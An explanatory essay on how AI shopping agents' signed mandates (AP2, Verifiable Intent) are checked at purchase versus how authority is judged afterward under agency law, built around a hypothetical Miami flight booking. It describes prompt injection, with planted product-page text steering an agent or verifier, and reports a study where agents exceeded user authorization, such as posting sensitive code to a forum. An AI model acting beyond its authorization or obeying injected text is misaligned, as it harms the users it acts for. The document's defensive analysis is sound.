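# The gap between checking an AI agent's action at execution and judging its authority afterward

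## Checking an action before it happens and judging it afterward

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone by taking actions, such as searching for a flight, filling in the booking form and paying. The person or organization that gives it the task is the principal. Before an action takes effect, software can compare it with limits that the principal approved in advance, such as a maximum price. Afterward, if the principal disputes the action, a court, an arbitrator or a card issuer may have to decide whether the agent had authority for it. An action can be within the limits and still be found unauthorized, because authority also depends on what the principal evidently wanted, not only on what someone thought to write down.

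The terms "principal," "agent" and "authority" come from the law of agency, which developed around human representatives. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often consult, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. Because software cannot consent, Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, call AI agents tools and warn against equating them with human agents. They still find agency law useful as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet when software acts for people.

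### What each judgment decides

The mandate is the principal's recorded instruction and limits. A constraint is a limit written so that software can test it, and the verifier is the software that tests it or the party running that software. Payment protocols already standardize some of this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Google's Agent Payments Protocol stores cryptographically signed mandates with entries for price limit, merchant preference and refundability.

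The verifier checks an action after the agent proposes it and before anything irrevocable happens. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that designers of these systems conflate two questions when making this check. The first, whether the action would follow the rules, has a yes-or-no answer that anyone can confirm later, for example by checking whether the ticket cost less than the limit. The second is whether the action would do what the user wanted. In their view, software can only estimate this, and nobody can settle it afterward, because the user's state of mind is unobservable and later feedback depends heavily on how things turned out.

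A verifier also has only the constraints and the details of the proposed action, and sometimes not even all of the constraints. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer sees a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, but cannot see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that runs the agent.

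A tribunal, meaning any body that rules on a completed action, has more evidence and more time than a check made before the action. *Comment for 1026.12*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, lists steps that a card issuer may take when a cardholder reports unauthorized use. The issuer may compare the purchase with the cardholder's earlier buying pattern, look at where the goods went, and ask what the cardholder knows about the person who used the card and that person's authority. This information, which a typical mandate doesn't contain, lets the tribunal give the instruction a purposive reading, interpreting it in light of what the principal was evidently trying to achieve.

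The tribunal looks for actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wishes it to act that way. The tribunal must therefore judge the action as of the moment it happened, and later events do not count against the agent. It can reach a definite ruling on what it was reasonable to believe without knowing what the principal privately wanted, which partly answers the worry that intent can never be confirmed. It is unclear what it means for software to believe something reasonably, so the natural substitute for an AI agent is to ask what a reasonable person with the same instruction and the same facts would have understood.

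Actual authority extends beyond the employer's express words. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The employer never mentioned FedEx or a price. They conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive option, given the urgency and the lack of direction. By the same reasoning, an assistant can lack authority for an act that fits the employer's words if no sensible assistant would have thought the employer wanted it.

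Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent has authority. *AI Agents and the Law*, an earlier paper by the same two authors (Riedl and Desai, 2025), gives the example of an employee with the title of vice president of operations, a business card and a purchase order. A seller may rely on these and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company had privately told the employee not to sign it. An act can therefore lie outside the agent's actual authority and still bind the principal, so calling it "unauthorized" settles the matter between principal and agent but does not by itself determine who pays.

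### An hour in Miami

A hypothetical case shows how the check before an action and the judgment afterward can differ. It adapts an example in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the American law firm Goodwin, but the route and prices are invented here. A traveler authorizes an AI agent to book a flight from São Paulo to Denver for at most $900, with one stop and one checked bag. The agent finds a ticket for $780 with a stop in Miami and one bag included. The verifier checks the ticket's route, price, number of stops and baggage allowance against the mandate. All four pass, and the agent pays.

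The ticket allows 60 minutes in Miami. According to Miami International Airport's *Domestic Arrivals*, passengers arriving from abroad, with exceptions for Canada and the Bahamas, go through passport control, collect their luggage, clear customs and recheck their bags before a connecting flight. The airport promises no particular time for this, and the time needed will vary, according to its page *Connecting Flights at MIA*. If the plane from São Paulo lands 20 minutes late, the traveler has 40 minutes for these steps and the walk to the Denver gate.

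Goodwin argues that the user could dispute such a ticket as unauthorized because the request implied that the ticket had to be usable in the real world. This argument is good but might not succeed, since the airline offered the connection for sale, some passengers would make it, and the traveler left the choice of flight to the agent and paid $120 less than the limit.

There is also a middle position, because a human agent owes the principal a duty of care as well as a duty to stay within authority. A human who picked this ticket might have had authority to book it but done the job badly. Software owes no such duty, so the traveler would have to complain to the company that supplied the agent. A tribunal could take any of these views. Suppose it agrees with the traveler that no reasonable person given that instruction would have thought the traveler wanted a connection they would probably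 miss.

### Four combinations

With a pass or a fail at the check, and a later ruling for or against authority, there are four possible results.

| | Within actual authority | Outside actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | A $780 ticket with three hours in Miami | The $780 ticket with 60 minutes in Miami |
| **Check fails** | An $840 ticket with three hours in Miami that lists no free bag, although the traveler's airline status includes one | A $1,400 ticket |

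The $780 ticket with three hours in Miami was authorized but not necessarily the best option, since the traveler might have preferred another airline or a later departure. Like the assistant who chose FedEx, the agent had room to choose.

Constraints exist for cases like the $1,400 ticket, where the verifier blocks the purchase and a tribunal would have agreed. But even a correct block can cost the user money if it comes halfway through a task. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. The user had permitted only the required application documents, so a security monitor ends the process, leaving the application incomplete, and the user forfeits the deposit. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided to hand over the data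 and save the money, but the monitor didn't give the user that choice.

In the case of the $840 ticket, the check blocks a purchase that the principal wanted. The verifier stops the purchase because the ticket's baggage allowance is zero. But the traveler asked for a checked bag to get a suitcase to Denver, and the traveler's airline status already covers the suitcase. The instruction, read for its purpose, therefore permits this ticket. Usually no tribunal will rule on that, because there was no purchase to dispute. The traveler loses a good fare, perhaps without knowing it, and the error would not appear in a count of disputes.

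A $910 ticket, however, is outside the agent's authority even if the traveler would gladly have paid the extra $10, because the $900 limit was express. Riedl and Desai discuss a human agent who has permission to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the overspend is beyond the agent's authority, the agent has to cover the extra $50.

The remaining case, the hour in Miami, is a verified but unauthorized action. It met every constraint, but a tribunal later holds that it was outside the agent's actual authority. Real purchases raise the same difficulty on a small scale. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They suggest that a request for groceries could carry an implied instruction to get the best price. They also concede that during a shortage, such as one after an outbreak of bird flu, an agent has to weigh paying a high price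 against not buying a staple.

The retailer's check also passed in Luitel's shirt example, but for a simpler reason. The user stated a limit, but it never reached the retailer. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider put the limit in a signed record, which the retailer would check the purchase against at checkout. Such a record would not have stopped the Miami booking, because the traveler never set a minimum connection time.

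*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) separates whether an agent was allowed to act from whether the act met the obligation the agent took on. Under this scheme, an agent that books the wrong airport had valid authorization but failed in performance. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work for a company that is proposing its own system for ruling on such failures, so they have a reason to draw this distinction, but it is a sensible one for engineers. In agency law, the test of authority itself includes whether the principal wished the act done, so the same booking can count as "authorized" in a protocol's records and "unauthorized" before a tribunal.

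### Theft, forgery, non-delivery and regret

Several other kinds of dispute also begin when a principal refuses to accept a charge. In one, a thief who is not acting as anyone's agent steals the traveler's card and buys a ticket to Denver. Under the CFPB's guidance, a purchase by someone who got the card through robbery or fraud is unauthorized use. But if the cardholder gave a family member or coworker the card and permission to use it, and that person then exceeds the permission, the cardholder is liable until they notify the issuer that the permission has ended. The agent in the Miami example resembles the coworker more than the thief, and much of the argument over who bears the loss is about how close that resemblance is.

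A forged mandate is a failure of the check itself. Someone might change the traveler's limit from $900 to $9,000, or invent the approval altogether. Digital signatures help expose this by letting a retailer or payment service confirm who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it. In Miami, the signature was genuine and every figure was true. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, calls it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. A borderline case arises when an attacker hijacks the agent's reasoning and steers it to a purchase inside the limits. There is a wrongdoer, as in a theft, but the mandate is genuine and every constraint passes, so for the verifier the purchase is in the same category as the Miami ticket.

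If the airline cancels the flight to Denver, the traveler has a complaint against the airline, and the agent's authority is irrelevant. This is a separate ground for dispute under US credit card rules. The CFPB explains that a cardholder may dispute a charge for goods or services "not accepted" or "not delivered" as agreed. In the Miami example, by contrast, the airline was ready to provide exactly what it had sold.

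Regret is the hardest to tell apart, because the evidence can look the same. The traveler's meeting falls through, or a cheaper fare appears the next day, and the traveler now says that the agent should never have booked. Goodwin warns merchants that a consumer who later regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because delegations to AI agents are so often imprecise. The rule that authority depends on the time of action settles many of these cases. The meeting was canceled after the booking, so the cancellation is irrelevant, whereas the hour in Miami was already part of the itinerary when the agent paid. Desai and Riedl note that a principal who gave an agent wide discretion and later regrets it is still bound by the agent's acts, so long as they were reasonable.

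A traveler's objection after a booking doesn't prove that they would have objected beforehand. They might have been happy to risk a tight connection to save $120, then lost their nerve a week later. A tribunal would want evidence from before the dispute, such as a history of booking long connections.

One Mile at a Time's *Can You Cancel Flights For A Refund Within 24 Hours Of Booking?* summarizes a US rule for reservations made at least seven days before departure. Airlines must either let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold a quoted fare for 24 hours. Where the airline offers the refund, a traveler who notices the hour in Miami on the day of booking and simply regrets the purchase can cancel without proving anything about authority.

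## How a signed mandate is checked when the agent acts

In the Miami example, the verifier was one program that could see the whole mandate. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), several companies each check part of it. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and development now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for proving identity online. The current version is 0.2, and its mandates differ considerably from those in version 0.1.

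AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In one, the user is present, sees the final order and approves it. In the other, the autonomous mode, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves, and the agent later buys something that fits them. The protocol has five roles, and one company may fill several. The shopping agent finds the product and places the order. The merchant sells the product. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details, and the merchant's payment processor takes the money. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve and records their consent.

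### An autonomous purchase, step by step

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for one pair of gold sneakers that costs $199. The purchase goes as follows.

1. The user gives the shopping agent a task, and the agent drafts two open mandates. The open checkout mandate lists what the agent may buy and where, which in the sample is one shoe in a women's size 9 from one shop. The open payment mandate limits the payment to $200 and to that shop. They are "open" because no particular order exists yet.
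2. The trusted surface shows both drafts to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and then signs them with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The mandates also contain the agent's own public key, so that no other agent can use them, and an expiry time, which in the sample is one hour later.
3. With the user gone, the agent puts together an order at the shop. The shop signs the order, which fixes the items and the price.
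4. The agent writes two closed mandates, one approving this order and one approving this payment, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's order, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures and tests the payment against each constraint: whether $199 is within the limit, whether the currency is right, and whether the shop is on the list. If everything passes, it releases a payment token that stands in for the card. The card network may run the same checks.
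6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop confirms that the hash matches its current order and that the items meet the constraints, then asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

Either the user or the company that supplies the agent can sign in step 2. If the user signs, they use a credential from an outside issuer that the verifiers trust. In the other arrangement, which the sample uses, the company signs after collecting the user's consent. The verifiers then have to trust the company, and in a later dispute its signature is the company's statement that the user agreed.

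The product test compares product numbers. In one example from the documentation, the order must include a pair of shoes, in either the "Red Style" or the "Blue Style," and a pair of socks. An order for the red shoes and the socks passes, but an order for both pairs of shoes fails, and so does an order without the socks. The words "Red Style" are only a label, so the order would still pass if the shop had given the red shoes' number to a green pair.

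When a test fails, the verifier has to return a signed receipt with an error code. An invalid signature ends the attempt, as does a mandate that does not cover the purchase. The verifier returns a separate code, "unresolved constraint," when it does not recognize a constraint or cannot evaluate it. AP2 counts an unknown constraint as failed, but the agent may then bring the user back to approve the final order in person. A merchant that doubts it can meet the user's needs may also require this approval. Receipts also stop an agent from using the same permission twice, because the agent may not use an open mandate for another order until it has a receipt rejecting the previous order.

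These rules would have helped in Luitel's shirt example. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) explains how AP2 fits into the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for the wider shopping process. Once both sides enable the extension, the agent's platform must supply signed proof that the user authorized the specific order and payment. A user who had said not to buy would presumably have signed nothing, so the retailer would have had to refuse the sale.

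### Why a language model may not do the checking

AP2 requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, which always returns the same result for the same input. This applies even if the merchant or the credential provider uses a language model to communicate with the agent. The trusted surface may not use a language model at all.

AP2 uses deterministic code to check the mandate because language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text, such as on a product page, and the model follows it as an instruction. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent this, and therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. If a language model did the checking, the product page that misled the agent might mislead the verifier too. Text on a page can't change the result when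 code compares two numbers, such as 199 and 200. Deterministic code also lets someone else repeat the check months later and get the same result, which AP2's dispute procedure depends on.

For the same reason, a company that signs mandates on its users' behalf must keep the signing key where the language model cannot reach it. For the agent's own key, the documentation suggests that ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it.

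The designers do not claim that any of this leads to good purchases. They accept that planted text could steer the agent to a bad product, but argue that the constraints strictly limit the damage. How much protection this gives depends on the mandate. With a $200 limit, one shop and one product, an attacker can achieve very little. With a $5,000 limit and no list of shops, the constraints still hold, but an attacker could misdirect up to $5,000.

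Deterministic code does not protect the step in which the shopping agent, normally a language model, turns the user's request into constraints. AP2 leaves the method to whoever builds the agent, and the only safeguard is the user's own reading of the mandate on the trusted surface. If a user asks for trail running shoes, the agent drafts a mandate for a road shoe, and the user approves it without noticing, every later check will pass.

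Deterministic checking also restricts what a mandate can contain. Anyone may add a new type of constraint to AP2, but they must define its name, its data format and the algorithm that evaluates it. Such an algorithm is easy to write for a price but hard to write for a matter of taste.

### Enforceable and descriptive fields in Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which the company developed with Google and published as a draft, uses a similar chain of signatures. Mastercard designed it to work with AP2 and with other payment protocols. For an autonomous purchase it has three layers:

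- Layer 1 identifies the user. The credential provider signs a record that links the user's email address and the last four digits of the card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
- Layer 2 is the user's permission for a task. The user signs the constraints with the device key and names the agent's key. This permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- Layer 3 is the purchase. The agent signs the final payment details for the card network and the final order for the merchant, and a shared hash ties the two together. These records last about five minutes.

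Layer 3 isn't needed when the user is present. The user signs the final order and payment in Layer 2, which then lasts about 15 minutes.

In Mastercard's example of an autonomous task, a user asks an agent to buy a racket and some balls from Tennis Warehouse for under $300. Under the specification, software enforces the mandate's amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys. Product name, brand, color and size are descriptive fields, which provide context but do not block a purchase. If the user had asked for a blue racket, the mandate could include the word "blue," but an agent could still buy a green one for $150.

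The user can restrict the purchase to blue rackets by approving a list of specific products, since the allowed items are a constraint. But someone then has to look up the product numbers of blue rackets beforehand, and the agent cannot buy a blue racket it discovers later.

Under Verifiable Intent, as under AP2, a verifier rejects any mandate containing a constraint it does not recognize. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in a proposal also titled *Verifiable Intent*, explain that a constraint nobody can evaluate would leave the agent's authority without a limit. They want to add constraints on outside conditions, such as whether a stock exchange is open.

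Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, had a broader aim when he announced the specification. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026), he asks how we can know that an agent is doing exactly what we asked and nothing more. Verifiable Intent can show this for the $300 and for Tennis Warehouse. It doesn't check the racket's color, but it gives people useful evidence to compare the racket with afterward.

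### "Cool red shoes in my size"

Software may be able to test little of an ordinary request, as the sample mandate in version 0.1 of AP2 shows. The mandate contains one sentence from the user, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size," and five other fields. The merchant and product fields are empty, and the other three require a refundable purchase, set a deadline of September 16, 2025, and turn off confirmation of the cart. A comment in docs.rs' *mandate.rs*, a software implementation of AP2, says that turning off confirmation lets the agent buy without further approval once the conditions are met, and that this is possible only if the user signed the mandate.

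The sample also includes an order that fits this mandate: a product named "Cool Shoes Max" for $120.

| Part of the request | What software could test |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The order's date, August 26, 2025, is before the deadline |
| Refundable | The payment record gives a refund period of 30 days |
| Confirmation | The setting allows the agent to buy without asking again |
| Merchant | Nothing, because the field is empty |
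| Product | Nothing, because the field is empty |
| Price | Nothing, because the mandate has no price limit |
| "Red" | Nothing here, but a catalog with a color field would make a test possible |
| "In my size" | Nothing here, but a test would be possible with the user's size and the shoe's size |
| "Cool" | Nothing |

The $120 order passes every check in the table that software could test. A refundable $1,200 pair of blue boots, two sizes too small, would also pass. Sellers choose their products' names, so "Cool Shoes Max" is weak evidence that the shoes are cool. The order also doesn't include a color or a size.

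"Red" and "in my size" fail because data is missing, and better catalogs and user profiles could fix that. But no algorithm can determine whether this user would find a shoe "cool", and the user may not know either until they see it.

Version 0.2 moves this difficulty to when the mandate is drafted. The gold sneaker mandate names one exact product, with the size included in the product number, so the shop can check everything the user signed. The agent translated what the user wanted into that product number while drafting the mandate, and the user accepted the result. This helps users who read the screen, because they can judge a named shoe better than they can predict how an agent will interpret "cool." But it suits a shopper with a particular shoe in mind much better than one who wants the agent to keep looking for a month.

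The newer version of AP2 also dropped the refundability entry that Davis Wright Tremaine described. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints on the order itself, the allowed merchants and the allowed items. In the gold sneaker sample, the shop's signed order lists 30-day returns, but no standard constraint compares that with what the user wanted.

### The Miami ticket under AP2

The traveler set conditions on route, price, stops and baggage, but version 0.2 has a ready-made constraint only for price. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines a date constraint, which limits when the payment happens rather than when the plane leaves.

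The agent could work around this by searching first and asking the traveler to approve a list of particular flights. The traveler could then see the hour in Miami before signing, although fares may change or sell out before the agent buys. The agent could instead ask for a mandate that limits only the price and the airline, but a $780 ticket to Dallas would pass that check.

AP2 also allows airlines and agent companies to define new constraints for route, stops and baggage. The verifier needs constraints like these to test all four conditions in the example, so suppose they have been defined. The agent finds the $780 ticket, the airline signs the order, and the agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider compares 78,000 cents with the limit of 90,000, confirms that the currency is dollars and the airline is on the list, and releases a token. The airline confirms that the hash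 matches its order. It then checks the route and confirms that the ticket's one stop meets the maximum of one and its one bag meets the minimum of one. The payment goes through, and both receipts record a success.

The airline's order probably includes the arrival and departure times in Miami, so a reader can work out that the connection is 60 minutes. But the software has no constraint to compare that with.

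A less capable verifier might have served the traveler better. If the airline's software did not recognize the new constraint on stops, it would have to reject the mandate as unresolved. The agent could then ask the traveler to approve the final itinerary, and the traveler might notice the one-hour connection in Miami. That would be luck, since the connection time would have nothing to do with the rejection.

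### What each verifier sees

Neither the credential provider nor the airline sees the whole mandate in this example. Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent use selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal some fields of a signed document and hide others without invalidating the signature. The signed document contains a hash in place of each field that can be hidden. The agent gives each verifier the fields it needs, and the verifier hashes them and compares the results with the hashes in the document. Each hash includes random data so that a merchant can't discover a hidden value by hashing likely ones until one matches. AP2 also permits decoy hashes, which make it harder to tell how many fields the agent is hiding.

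The credential provider therefore learns the $900 limit, the $780 price and the name of the airline, but not the itinerary. The airline learns the conditions on the route, stops and baggage, but not the limit. This protects the traveler's privacy and could also affect the price, since an airline that knew the traveler would pay $900 might have less reason to offer a ticket for $780. If the mandate allowed five airlines, the agent would show this airline only its own entry in the list.

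The agent can choose what to reveal, even though AP2 counts it as a potential attacker. Hiding entries does not give the agent more freedom. If it reveals nothing from the list of allowed merchants, that constraint fails.

The drawback is that a purchase can look normal to each verifier but odd as a whole. For example, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Under AP2, a credential provider would see a small payment to an approved grocer, but not the eggs. The grocer would see the eggs and their price, but not the user's grocery budget. Even a verifier that checked more than the constraints would have only part of the information.

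### What AP2 re-verifies in a dispute

The pieces come back together if the user disputes the purchase. The hash of the merchant's order appears in both the checkout mandate and the payment mandate, so an investigator can match them. AP2 then requires these steps:

- Repeat the merchant's checks on the checkout mandate, including every constraint.
- Calculate the hash of the merchant's signed order again.
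- Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate.
- Verify the payment mandate against the same order.
- Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

If every step succeeds, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The procedure would expose a forged mandate, an altered order or a receipt from a different purchase. It would also expose a merchant that skipped a constraint, which is useful because the merchant that checks the order also profits from the sale.

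For the Miami ticket, however, every step would succeed, because the same code would compare the same numbers and reach the same result as on the day of the purchase. *ADRP* (2026), a proposal for handling disputes over agents' work, starts from a similar limit, which is that proving what an agent did does not prove that it satisfied the mandate.

AP2 doesn't specify how to use the evidence to resolve a dispute, how long companies must keep the records, or how an investigator obtains them. Mastercard lists dispute resolution as outside the scope of Verifiable Intent. AP2's documentation does suggest that a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of the complaint. That comparison would work well if the traveler had received a ticket to Dallas, but not for the Miami ticket, which matches the mandate.

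An issuer looking further might struggle to get the evidence. The payment records that reach the card network do not include the itinerary. The merchant and the shopping agent have the checkout mandate, but version 0.2 provides no automated way to request it from them. Version 0.1 defined a field for the user's original request, such as the sentence about red shoes, but version 0.2 does not. To find out what the traveler asked for, a tribunal would probably need the conversation from the company that runs the agent.

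Card companies have begun to work on part of this problem. EMVCo, which maintains the EMV specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agent payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized, which merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange today.

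## Why a passed check does not show that the action was wanted

The $780 ticket met every constraint in the mandate, yet the traveler would probably have missed the connection in Miami. There are four common arguments for why a check at execution cannot rule out such results. Two come from theoretical computer science, one is about the nature of intent, and one is about what mandates leave out. The computer science arguments are the most rigorous, but they explain the least about the Miami ticket.

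### What a monitor can enforce

An execution monitor is a mechanism that observes a program's steps one at a time and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. A verifier that blocks an agent's forbidden actions fits this description. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what kinds of rules such a mechanism can enforce. The rule must meet three conditions:

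- Anyone applying it can judge each run of the program by itself, without knowing what the program would have done in other runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Informally, they require that some particular bad thing never happens.

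One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, and then stops the program the first time it tries to send a message.

In another example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. The seller might do nothing. This never becomes a permanent violation of the rule that paid services must be provided, because the service could still come at the next step.

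Applied to AI agents, the argument would go like this:

1. A verifier is an execution monitor. It has a record of what the agent has done and is about to do, and all it can do is stop the agent.
2. Execution monitors can enforce only safety properties.
3. "The agent does what the principal wants" is not a safety property.
4. Therefore, a verifier cannot enforce it.

Schneider proved the second premise, but the third is true only of some wants. The traveler wants to arrive in Denver, and no check at the time of purchase can guarantee that. The traveler may also want the choice of airline not to depend on commissions paid to the agent's supplier. A single booking can't show whether it did, because that depends on what the agent would have booked if the commissions had been different. Rules about information flow are unenforceable in Schneider's framework for the same reason.

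The rule "never buy a ticket with less than two hours in Miami" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, when the agent pays. The flight times are available before then. Even "never make an unauthorized purchase" has roughly the form of a safety property, since agency law judges authority as of the time of the act. But Schneider's monitors need a computable test for each step, and the verifier has no way to compute whether a given purchase is unauthorized.

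Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, a monitor cannot enforce a fixed limit on how long anyone waits for a resource, because it cannot stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. If the airline changed its schedule after the sale, the traveler's verifier could observe the change but not prevent it.

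### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't.

For example, no algorithm can tell, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever buy a nonrefundable ticket. If an algorithm could, it could also tell whether any given calculation ever finishes, because someone could build an agent that runs the calculation and buys a nonrefundable ticket only once the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell this for every calculation.

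Bhatia and Neuman describe a 2025 review of agent security by Shi and colleagues that draws on this theorem. For intent, the argument would be:

1. "Acts as the user wants" is a nontrivial property of an agent's behavior.
2. No algorithm can decide such a property for every agent and every input.
3. Therefore, no verifier can determine whether an action is what the user wants.

Checking one action can be simple even when checking all of an agent's possible behavior is not. When an agent buys a travel ticket, for example, the verifier at checkout has a single proposed ticket with a fixed price, route and timetable. It can compare the ticket's 60-minute connection with the required minimum using simple arithmetic, however complicated the program that chose the ticket.

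In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) draw this distinction in a formal model of agents that change while they work, for example by installing new tools. They show that no general method can compute everything an agent could bring about by combining permitted actions, because those actions may include running arbitrary programs. A system therefore has to use an overestimate. If the overestimate is within the limits, so is the agent, but the system will sometimes refuse an agent that would have done no harm. By contrast, software can decide whether one action's requested effects are within the limits by looking at that action alone.

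When an action is itself a program, such as a script that a coding agent asks to run, predicting what it will do can be as hard as predicting what the agent will do. A purchase is easier to check because its terms are written in the order. Rice's theorem is therefore a good reason not to certify an agent once and then let it make purchases unchecked, but a verifier could still have caught the Miami ticket.

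### Intent without a formal definition

Bhatia and Neuman do not rely on Rice's theorem. Their own argument is that intent isn't the kind of thing a check can confirm:

1. A check can be definitive only if there is a ground truth to compare its result with.
2. Intent offers none, because it has no formal definition, the user's mind is unobservable, and later feedback mostly measures what the user will tolerate.
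3. Therefore, a check of intent can only produce an estimate, and it is misleading to call the result "verified."

Some researchers use Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as an example. They consider its engineering sound and acknowledge that it does not claim to enforce a user's open-ended instructions with cryptography. They object to the name, which they fear could persuade auditors, regulators and users that mathematics has solved the problem of matching actions to intent.

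A check of intent gives only an estimate of what the user wanted. The lack of a formal definition of intent rules out certainty, but how much doubt remains depends on the case. "Ripe" has no formal definition either, yet a shopper who asked for ripe avocados and received rock-hard ones did not get what they wanted. If a traveler had written "I need at least two hours in Miami," there would be little doubt that a 60-minute connection was wrong. There is far more doubt about whether a particular shoe is "cool." Human assistants can't be certain what someone wants either, but people still trust them with errands. Courts avoid part of the problem by asking what it was reasonable to believe.

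The argument also does not explain what went wrong in Miami. The verifier there tested only the four written conditions, not intent, and its results were correct.

### Missing conditions and missing context

The remaining argument is the most ordinary:

1. A mandate contains only conditions that someone thought of and that software can test.
2. Whether the principal wants a purchase also depends on conditions that nobody wrote down.
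3. The verifier has the mandate, or part of it, and the proposed purchase, but little else.
4. Therefore, a purchase can meet every written condition and fail an unwritten one.

This is what happened in Miami. Unlike the theorems, the argument describes a practical limit, which better mandates can reduce. If the airline and the agent's supplier added a constraint on connection times, the $780 ticket would fail the check. But the next ticket might land at one New York airport and continue from another, and it would pass unless someone had anticipated that problem and added a constraint for it too.

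Even simple rules have this problem. Schneider points out that the rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has found every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. To check a formal rule against an informal requirement, Schneider suggests, among other things, working out what the rule implies in particular scenarios. An agent could do this for a flight mandate by showing the traveler several real tickets that the mandate would allow. A traveler who wouldn't think to specify a connection time might still object when shown a ticket with a 60-minute connection.

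Agents often misjudge unwritten limits. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorized, and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix but also publishes sensitive code in a forum reply, although the user never authorized it to post. The researchers deliberately left such actions possible in the test environment, because an agent may be able to do something it has no permission to do.

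Across four models and 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authorization 19.2% of the time. The rate was nearly the same whether the models were set to low reasoning effort (19.3%) or high (19.1%). It may well be lower in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations that had already caused trouble. These figures measure the agents' behavior, not a verifier's accuracy. But a verifier that checked only whether the agent had access to the forum, or only whether it had fixed the error, would have passed the run with the forum post.

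Software can try to fill in the missing limits, but it can grant too few permissions or too many. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested how well language models infer from a task description which permissions an agent needs. RoBERTa-large withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and it also granted some that the tasks did not need. Claude Haiku withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks.

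### Could a language model judge the purpose?

A current language model given the traveler's request and the itinerary would probably flag the connection in Miami as too short, even if nobody had written a constraint on connection times. A payment system could run such a model alongside the deterministic checks and allow only purchases that passed both. Planted text could cause the model to approve a bad ticket or reject a good one, but it could not raise the $900 limit.

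Zhang and Zhang's formal model makes clear what this extra judgment can and cannot contribute. In it, an action may go ahead only if it meets three groups of conditions:

- The user's permission is still current, and the effects that the action requests are within it. Software can decide this from the action alone, apart from keeping track of whether the permission has expired.
- The agent has not changed in a way that the permission doesn't cover, and any delegation to another agent was allowed. The overestimate of what the agent could do is also within the limits. Software can decide all this from its records of the agent.
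- The action serves the goal, and belongs to the stage of the task, that the user authorized. Zhang and Zhang assign this question to a "semantic oracle."

In computer science, an oracle is a component that theorists assume can answer some question, without explaining how to build it. Zhang and Zhang assume that their oracle is sound, meaning it rejects every action outside the authorized goal or stage, though it may also reject some good actions. They leave building a usable oracle, or doing without one, to future research.

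They then prove that an agent's effects stay within limits set by the user. In simplified form, where ⊆ means "is contained in," the proof is:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current permission ⊆ user's limit

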